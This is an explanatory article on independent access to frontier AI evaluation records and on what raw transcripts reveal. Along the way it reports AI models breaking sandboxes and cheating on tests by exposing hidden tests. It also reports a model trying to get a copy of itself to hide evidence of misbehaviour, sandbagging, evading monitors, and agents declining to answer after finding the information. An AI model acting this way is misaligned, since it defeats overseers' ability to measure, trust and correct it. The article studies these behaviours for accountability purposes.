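# Independent researchers' access to frontier AI evaluation data

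## What a model evaluation records and who holds the records

In an evaluation, a tester gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the result. The companies that build the most capable systems, often called frontier models, test them for skills such as coding, for dangerous abilities such as designing a virus or breaking into a computer network, and for misbehaviour such as deceiving users. They publish results in a system card, a report that comes out with the model and can run to nearly 200 pages. Much of what people outside the company know about a model's risks comes from that report.

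AI developers run most of the tests on their models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes much the same arrangement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluation data means everything a test produces or depends on, from the final score to the full record of each attempt. A system card contains a small part of this data. The dispute over access is about who outside the company may see the rest and what they may then publish.

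### From a task to a sentence in a system card

One biology test in the Opus 5 card illustrates what the records are. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon. Skill at designing biological sequences would be an early sign that it could. The task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that had tested 57 skilled people on it since 2018. Participants get RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed laboratory measurement. They predict the number for further sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The records at this stage are the task files, the answer key, the human scores, and two thresholds that Anthropic set at the 75th percentile of the human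 scores and at the top human score.

Developers also choose which versions of a model to test. They save copies, called snapshots, at various points in training, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran the biology tests on several snapshots and on the helpful-only version, and for each test it reported the highest score across the snapshots. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but it raises the estimate slightly. If three snapshots were equally able and their scores varied only by chance (normally distributed), the highest score would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their shared mean. Anthropic has a table of scores by snapshot, which would show how much this matters.

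The model then worked in a closed computing environment with standard scientific software and a graphics processor. It had two hours of tool use and could use up to one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In a second variant, the model also received eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts and had 24 hours and two million tokens to improve on them. The prompt and a list of such settings make up another record.

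Each model made eight attempts. Each attempt left a transcript containing the prompt, everything the model wrote, each command it ran and the result. The transcript includes the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each attempt also left the files the model submitted: predictions, new sequences and a report on its method.

Anthropic sent these outputs to Dyno, which graded them against the rubric it had used for people, so a second company handled some of the data on this test. The predictions are scored by Spearman correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the sequences with the true ranking and equals 1 when the two are identical. The designs are scored by the true value of the best sequence the model proposed. Anthropic also added two measures not reported in earlier cards, the correlation on the top 5% of sequences and the median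 design score, because it found that they distinguished better between recent models. It disclosed the change and kept its thresholds on the old measures. Only someone with the model's prediction for every sequence could check whether using the top 10% instead would give similar results.

Anthropic then reports the eight scores as a mean and a chart. The chart shows single attempts as points, but Anthropic left out the points below the median human. Another panel shows the range from a model's worst attempt to its best, so a reader can see the lowest and highest scores but not necessarily the ones between them.

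One sentence summarises all this: Opus 5 improved modestly on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model with restricted access, "matching top US labor-market performers". The executive summary omits that sentence and gives only the judgement that Opus 5 falls short of "CB-2", Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons.

Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic ranked it lower in that judgement because of other evidence. Anthropic's detailed example is a set of three runs, in each of which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early Opus 5 snapshot delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic concedes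 that it has not done this at scale. Anyone questioning the CB-2 decision would probably find those three transcripts more useful than most of the scores.

### The layers of evaluation data

The records fall into layers, roughly from the surface down. The right-hand column gives what Anthropic published about the RNA test.

| Layer | What an outsider could check with it | Published in the Opus 5 card |
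|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Whether the result passes the developer's own threshold | Means and ranges, in charts |
| Item-level results (the outcome of every single question or task) | Which items drive the average, and how large the margin of error is | Points for attempts above the human median; nothing per sequence |
| Transcripts | Whether the model solved the task, cheated, refused or hit a software fault | None |
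| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, or planned to hold back | None |
| Grader code and decisions | Whether the scoring is correct, and how borderline cases went | The names of the measures; no code or rubric |
| Test settings | Whether a comparison is fair and a rerun possible | Time, tokens, hardware, number of attempts; no prompt text |
| Results from earlier model versions | When an ability appeared in training, and how much the choice of version matters | The best snapshot's score |
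| Tests run but never reported | Whether the developer picked the favourable results | Nothing that would settle it |

Item-level results matter most when two averages are close or when a buyer has to choose. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The net gap is about 152 vulnerabilities. Mythos could have found everything Opus found plus 152 more, or it could have found 300 that Opus missed and missed 148 that Opus found. In the second case, a security team would benefit from running both models.

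Transcripts and reasoning traces bear on a harder problem. Help Net Security also reports a test in which Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, and Mythos 5, released in June, in 39%. That looks like a large improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was under evaluation more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. With the transcripts, an outsider could separate the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion from the others and compare the two rates. (Suspicion that the model never put into words would escape this too.)

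Developers search their own evaluation records. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of randomly sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and having a model check them for refusals and for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The sample covered two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. Readers of a system card get the finding and sometimes a few excerpts. In a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI added passages of reasoning that it had selected to illustrate behaviour it had flagged.

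Anthropic and OpenAI have both corrected published evaluation reports because of errors involving test settings. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", which describes a rather different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially misstated the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs. Both companies made these corrections openly, but a reader who had only the card could hardly have spotted the errors.

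The problem extends beyond system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the third parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The name of a test can also mislead. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" was accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. When several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

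Old records are also useful because graders change. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, since its policies, datasets and graders evolve. To measure a consistent trend over two years, researchers would need the older models' stored answers so that they could score them with today's grader.

Unreported tests are the hardest records for outsiders to request, because they do not know what to ask for. Anthropic lists some evaluations it skipped for Opus 5, including expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour) on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI says it dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them, and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". These reasons are plausible, but checking them would require a log of every test the company ran, including those it did not report.

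### Running a new test and reading an old one

Outsiders can already learn a great deal by testing the models themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes tests by the startup Gray Swan of how often models cheat a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps control of the conclusions. Access to a developer's files could not replace this kind of testing, because outsiders who run their own tests choose what to investigate.

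Access to a model does not replace access to the data. Developers often test versions that nobody can buy, such as Anthropic's snapshots and helpful-only models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the newest Anthropic card, thezvi notes that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Customers cannot repeat that test. Developers also retire the models they release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2.

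Customers also get a different system from the one the developer measured. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the system-level safeguards that surround the product. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and as Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's filters block a biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 5, so an academic who ran a biology test on Fable would sometimes be grading Opus 5. Fable 5.2 users also cannot switch off its reasoning, and TecAdmin adds that Anthropic tells them to leave out the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is.

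Reasoning traces are another gap, since developers often withhold them from customers or show only a summary. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave several invited organisations direct access to these traces because sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there.

Cost is a minor obstacle to rerunning small tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so eight attempts at the RNA task would cost at most $320, plus the graphics processor. The obstacle to rerunning that task is that its sequences are unpublished. Large tests can cost far more. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and if each used a million output tokens (a guess, for scale), a rerun at Anthropic's price would cost over $2 million.

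Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI judged that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat this, so over several weeks it shared the records of its test runs with outside assessors and asked them to criticise the method. It then changed the final procedure in response. The assessors needed the developer's data even though open models are the easiest for outsiders to test.

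A rerun is a new sample. If Opus 5 delivered all 30 proteins in a rerun, that would not explain why it stopped responding for eight hours in the run described in July's card.

### Who might receive the data

The public and academics without a contract get the system card and its list of corrections. Those academics can also use whatever they learn from a paid account, within the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reviewed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The companies did not release evaluations that others could reproduce, and they had suspended some researchers who reported flaws. Particular terms may have changed since the review.

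Invited evaluators are outside organisations that a developer has chosen and given non-public access under an agreement. OpenAI says it has supplied early snapshots, models with fewer safeguards and selected results of its own tests. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including those from the evaluator's own tests. The groups overlap. Gray Swan, which publishes independent rankings, also worked with OpenAI on tests for the Astra card.

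Government institutes also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5, Mythos 5.2 and Astra, and OpenAI's card for Astra has separate sections on the institute's findings about the model's alignment and how well its reasoning can be monitored. The institute ran these tests itself, which required access to the model. A government body could also ask for the developer's records.

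Unlike these other parties, regulators can compel companies to disclose information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two regimes. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories supply their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. A framework sets out how a company intends to assess and manage risk, but supplying one does not give the regulator any evaluation transcripts.

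## What raw results show that published scores do not

Anyone who has an evaluation's records can make four checks that a reader of the published score cannot: calculate a proper margin of error, regrade the answers, read the transcripts for cheating and broken tasks, and look for results the developer left out. In an invented example, models A and B each answer the same 500 questions once. A gets 350 right (70%) and B gets 330 (66%), so A's developer announces a 4-point lead.

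### Margins of error

The 500 questions are a sample of all those the tester could have asked, and a different 500 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. A reader who has only the totals must treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If p and q are the shares that A and B got right and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is

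SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With these scores, the standard error of A's 4-point lead over B is 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −1.8 points (B is better) to +9.8, so A's lead could easily be luck.

But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The item-level results give the overlap:

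| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 305 | 45 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 125 |

The models did equally well on 430 questions. The gap comes entirely from the 45 that only A solved (call this number x) and the 25 that only B solved (y). The paired standard error takes this into account:

SE = √[x + y − (x − y)²/n] / n

This is 1.7 points, which narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 7.3. The same two scores are now fairly good evidence that A is better at this kind of question.

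Nobody could have worked this out from the totals. If A had solved everything B solved plus 20 more questions, the standard error would have been 0.9 points. If the two models had never failed the same question, it would have been 3.6 points, which is larger than the estimate from the totals.

Item-level results also help when questions come in batches, such as ten questions about one document. A model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong, so 500 such questions carry less information than 500 unrelated ones, and both formulas will usually give too small an answer. To correct for this, researchers can add up the differences within each batch and measure how much the batch totals vary, but they need to know which batch each question belongs to. Reuel and colleagues include paired comparisons and clustered summaries of this kind among the methods a good evaluation report should describe.

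Sampling error is often a smaller problem than differences in what was tested and how. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a 41-point gap. The two organisations may have used different prompts or graders, or they may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. A researcher with the stored answers could probably find the cause within an afternoon.

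### Grading the answers again

A researcher who has the stored answers can rescore them with a corrected answer key or a stricter rule without running the model again. Medical researchers do something similar when they reanalyse patient-level data from a trial. In AI, rescoring is needed mostly because graders make mistakes, sometimes many.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It was a standard measure of coding ability from August 2024, when OpenAI released it, until early 2026. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. To screen out bad problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates when it built the set.

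OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

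The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for a strong model, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be others among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. OpenAI also examined few of the model's successes, so the audit could find overly strict tests, which cause failures, more easily than lenient tests, which let bad solutions pass.

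Regrading could change the scores substantially. The best score OpenAI cites is 80.9%, or about 404 problems. If that model solved none of the 82 flawed problems, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed half of the flawed ones, it solved 87% of the other 418. A model can pass flawed problems if it has memorized the official fixes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning trace mentioned the Django release that introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the problem description did not. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of at least some fixes or problem descriptions.

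Outsiders could have done part of this audit, since the problems and tests are public. But OpenAI used its 64 runs of o3 to decide where to look, and the Django example came from a reasoning trace. For a test with private questions, such as the RNA task in the Opus 5 card, only the developer and its partners could do any part of such an audit.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation.

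### Reading transcripts for cheating and broken tasks

Suppose a researcher reads A's transcripts from the invented test and sees that in 30 of its 350 successes, A found a file containing the answers and copied from it. Counting those as failures leaves A with 320 successes, below B's 330. B's 2-point lead is too small to show clearly that B is better, because the paired standard error is between 1.3 and 2.0 points, depending on which questions the 30 were.

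The researcher might prefer to drop those 30 questions for both models, since A's result on them means little. If B had failed all 30, B leads by 2.1 points on the remaining 470. If B had solved all 30, A leads by 4.3. So the winner can depend on how the researcher treats cheating, and working out the consequences takes both the transcripts and the item-level results. (The researcher should also read B's transcripts, of course.)

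METR (2026) faced this choice in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

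METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. Sol did this at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

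| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same runs. If METR had published only the figure from its usual rule, Sol would have looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. That rule probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which made the interval too wide to be useful.

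METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that its abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures and only loosely on the 100-odd tasks METR ran. METR published its definition of cheating and a few examples. With all the transcripts, another researcher could review the borderline cases and look for cheating that METR missed. They could also examine the prompts and task instructions, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

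Publishing the logs lets anyone do this kind of checking. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000 in total and released every log. They also used an AI tool called Docent to search the logs from four of the benchmarks.

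The search found that some scores were too high and others too low. Some agents found the answer by looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face, which raised their scores. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the instructions tell agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so strictly that they declined to answer even after finding the right information, which lowered their scores. In an airline customer-service test, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A company considering such an agent would want to know this, but an accuracy figure would not show it.

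Kapoor and colleagues also caught a mistake of their own. The scaffold, the software that connected the models to the airline test, had leaked test data to the models. The researchers noticed only when they read the logs, after spending a significant sum on the runs, and they excluded the results. Even careful evaluators who were looking for problems nearly published invalid scores. Developers' internal tests probably have similar faults, although nobody outside the companies can say how common they are.

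### Finding the results that nobody published

Selective reporting has a long history in medicine, where companies published favourable drug trials more readily than unfavourable ones.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models, had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. In each contest on the site, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates its ranking from these votes. Singh and colleagues studied about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

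If versions differ only by chance, picking the best of 27 inflates the score by about two standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three in the earlier biology example. Real versions also differ in quality, and picking the best one for release is a normal part of product development. The best score misleads readers who don't know how many other versions were scored.

The ranking did not show this. The researchers used records of individual battles, including 5,800 that they scraped from the site, in which they collected models' answers about their own identity. They also found that the site had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. The extra data could be a large advantage.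 In one experiment, a model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the researchers increased the share of Arena data in its training mix from zero to 70%.

The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and that the project began when they noticed that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Most of the battle records they used are public, so a sceptic could check much of the analysis. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

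That remedy suits a public website that receives every submission. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, nobody else sees how many attempts it made. There is also usually no second set of results to compare, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled have results from only one organisation.

The Evaluation Cards proposal, from June 2026, would have developers attach a standard record to each published evaluation, with a longer checklist that draws on 52 earlier papers. Under the checklist, an evaluator would say whether it had also run the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. It would describe any legal or strategic limits on what it could publish, and explain how it had dealt with the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results stay hidden. It would also say who received the results and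 when.

METR disclosed in its post on Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, and that the company could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of the review.

Under the checklist, evaluators also register their plans before they run a test. If a plan is confidential, they can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. Once they release the plan, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is unchanged. In the invented example, A's developer might commit to testing five named snapshots and reporting all five. But a hash proves only that the plan existed by a certain date. The developer could have run the test privately beforehand and then registered a plan it knew would turn out well. Ruling that out would take a complete log of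 the developer's computing, or an outsider who could see one.

Most of this part of the proposal has not been implemented yet. The working version of Evaluation Cards gathers what organisations have already published, and its designers leave it to separate registration systems to record decisions made before or during a test. It has a field for a link to a registered plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. The longer checklist is still going through rounds of expert consultation, and developers don't have to fill it in. Reuel and colleagues also worry that companies will present a well-completed card as proof of a good evaluation, when it is only proof of good documentation.

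### What raw data cannot settle

Complete records are little help if the test measures the wrong thing. The AssistantBench logs did show that scores partly reflected how cautious a model was, because agents had found the answers and then declined to give them. More often, the records contain no evidence of the problem. Even without flaws, SWE-bench Verified would consist of tidy changes to 12 Python projects, and transcripts could not establish how well success there predicts success on a bank's old, badly documented software. Reuel and colleagues point out that a test that measures an ability well in people may not measure the same ability in an AI system. Checking that takes different evidence, such as a study of how the model performs in real work.

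Test records also don't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch such open misconduct, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is plausible, but it means that when transcripts show no misconduct, it is hard to tell whether the model has improved or has become better at hiding. METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's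 internal systems, which a conventional pre-release test does not provide.

The last difficulty is the volume of material. The logs that Kapoor and colleagues released contain 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take roughly 60 years of full-time work, though this is an overestimate because such logs repeat a lot of text. In practice, researchers use AI tools for most of the reading, and these tools make mistakes.

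OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how many benchmark tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 of them broken. The biggest disagreement was over tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The AI reviewers were therefore weakest at finding a fault that inflates AI models' scores. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

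An AI reader's mistakes can also distort a comparison. Suppose an AI tool reads A's 350 successes, catches 27 of the 30 cases of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the 320 honest answers. Removing the 43 flagged answers leaves A with 307, so B appears to lead by 23 questions when its real lead is 10. If the tool also reads B's answers, it will wrongly flag 16 or 17 of them, and the lead will shrink to six or seven. A researcher should therefore use the tool on both models and have people check its work. If people read 100 randomly chosen transcripts that the tool had cleared and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate among all the cleared ones was below about 3%, which for A would still allow about nine missed cases.

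A check like this requires the cleared transcripts as well as the flagged ones, so outsiders could not run it on Anthropic's search for sandbagging.

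## Reviews and investigations by invited evaluators

Developers have shown invited evaluators some of the records that a system card leaves out. METR has carried out several of these reviews and usually publishes the terms it worked under. Its reports show how access grew before the agreements of October and November 2026, under which evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Early tests and OpenAI's terms

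METR began testing unreleased models while it was still a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When people later described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, METR corrected them. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would influence a release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks), and never gave it the version that went on sale. That version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, two areas where weakness had limited the earlier versions in the team's tests.

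By November 2025, OpenAI was describing three kinds of outside assessment. Some organisations run their own tests. Others review OpenAI's methods. After such a review for gpt-oss, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. In the third kind, specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists worked through biology scenarios with a helpful-only version, then scored how much it would help a novice and an expert like themselves.

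OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published give it broader control. An evaluator needs written approval before publishing, and the clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. OpenAI treats each snapshot as a separate unreleased model, so an evaluator who tested an early one can't simply publish once the finished product launches. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

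### Reviewing Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a long argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from 20 August to late October. Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and some raw data from its tests of the models' behaviour. It also shared the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below one of its safety thresholds.

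METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had ever seen the model underperform on purpose during training or penalised it for writing about deception in its reasoning traces, and whether the model had any unusual features that METR hadn't heard about. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

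Anthropic changed one answer after METR asked for details. It had first said that it put negligible training pressure on the reasoning traces. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which makes the traces less useful as evidence. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have learned this from transcripts alone, because they don't record how the company trained the model.

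METR had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

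METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide bad motives while doing complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple, because the model could have learned in training not to mention it, without having to reason about concealment.

METR went through a similar process the following February and March for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and describes it in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its own report after reading METR's first draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. METR has since reviewed parts of two later Anthropic risk reports, according to its *Updates*.

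### Judging what the company removed

In both reviews, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR accepted the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in knowing.
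- **Materiality:** whether any removed information affected METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025, the redactions included details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one another. METR found them reasonable but asked for a summary of some of the missing information about how far Opus 4 had advanced on earlier models, which Anthropic provided. In 2026, Anthropic removed five passages. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside, and should have cited operational security as well as public safety when explaining why it removed another.

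This check is useful because readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. But it covers only what Anthropic put in the report and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information that was never in the report, and METR did not assess whether it should have been included.

Some of that information changed METR's mind, and the 2026 review labels the objections that private correspondence resolved. In one case, METR had suggested that Anthropic analyse its transcripts from a set of impossible tasks to see whether the model put its decisions to cheat into words. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers have to trust Anthropic's summary of the transcripts and METR's judgement that the summary was good enough.

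Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the real score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

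### Checking an argument and assessing the risk

Checking a developer's argument is different from assessing the risk independently, because the developer chooses the claims and most of the evidence. The reviewer then judges whether the evidence supports the claims. METR could do some of this from public documents. To show that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

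In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the question and collects its own evidence. METR already had some evidence from earlier tests, in which it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though the comparison is rough because the software and detection methods differed. It also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its reasoning was switched off.

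METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement is therefore some reassurance, but not a second measurement of the risk.

Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing the 2026 review. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR says it wants to end companies' general right of veto and limit them to redactions in future.

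### One assessment across four companies

METR got closer to an independent assessment with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. It used information from the companies and ran its own tests.

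Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unsummarised, unedited reasoning traces. Each company also answered METR's questions about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use in the public version. METR wrote the public version itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor changes in response to their comments.

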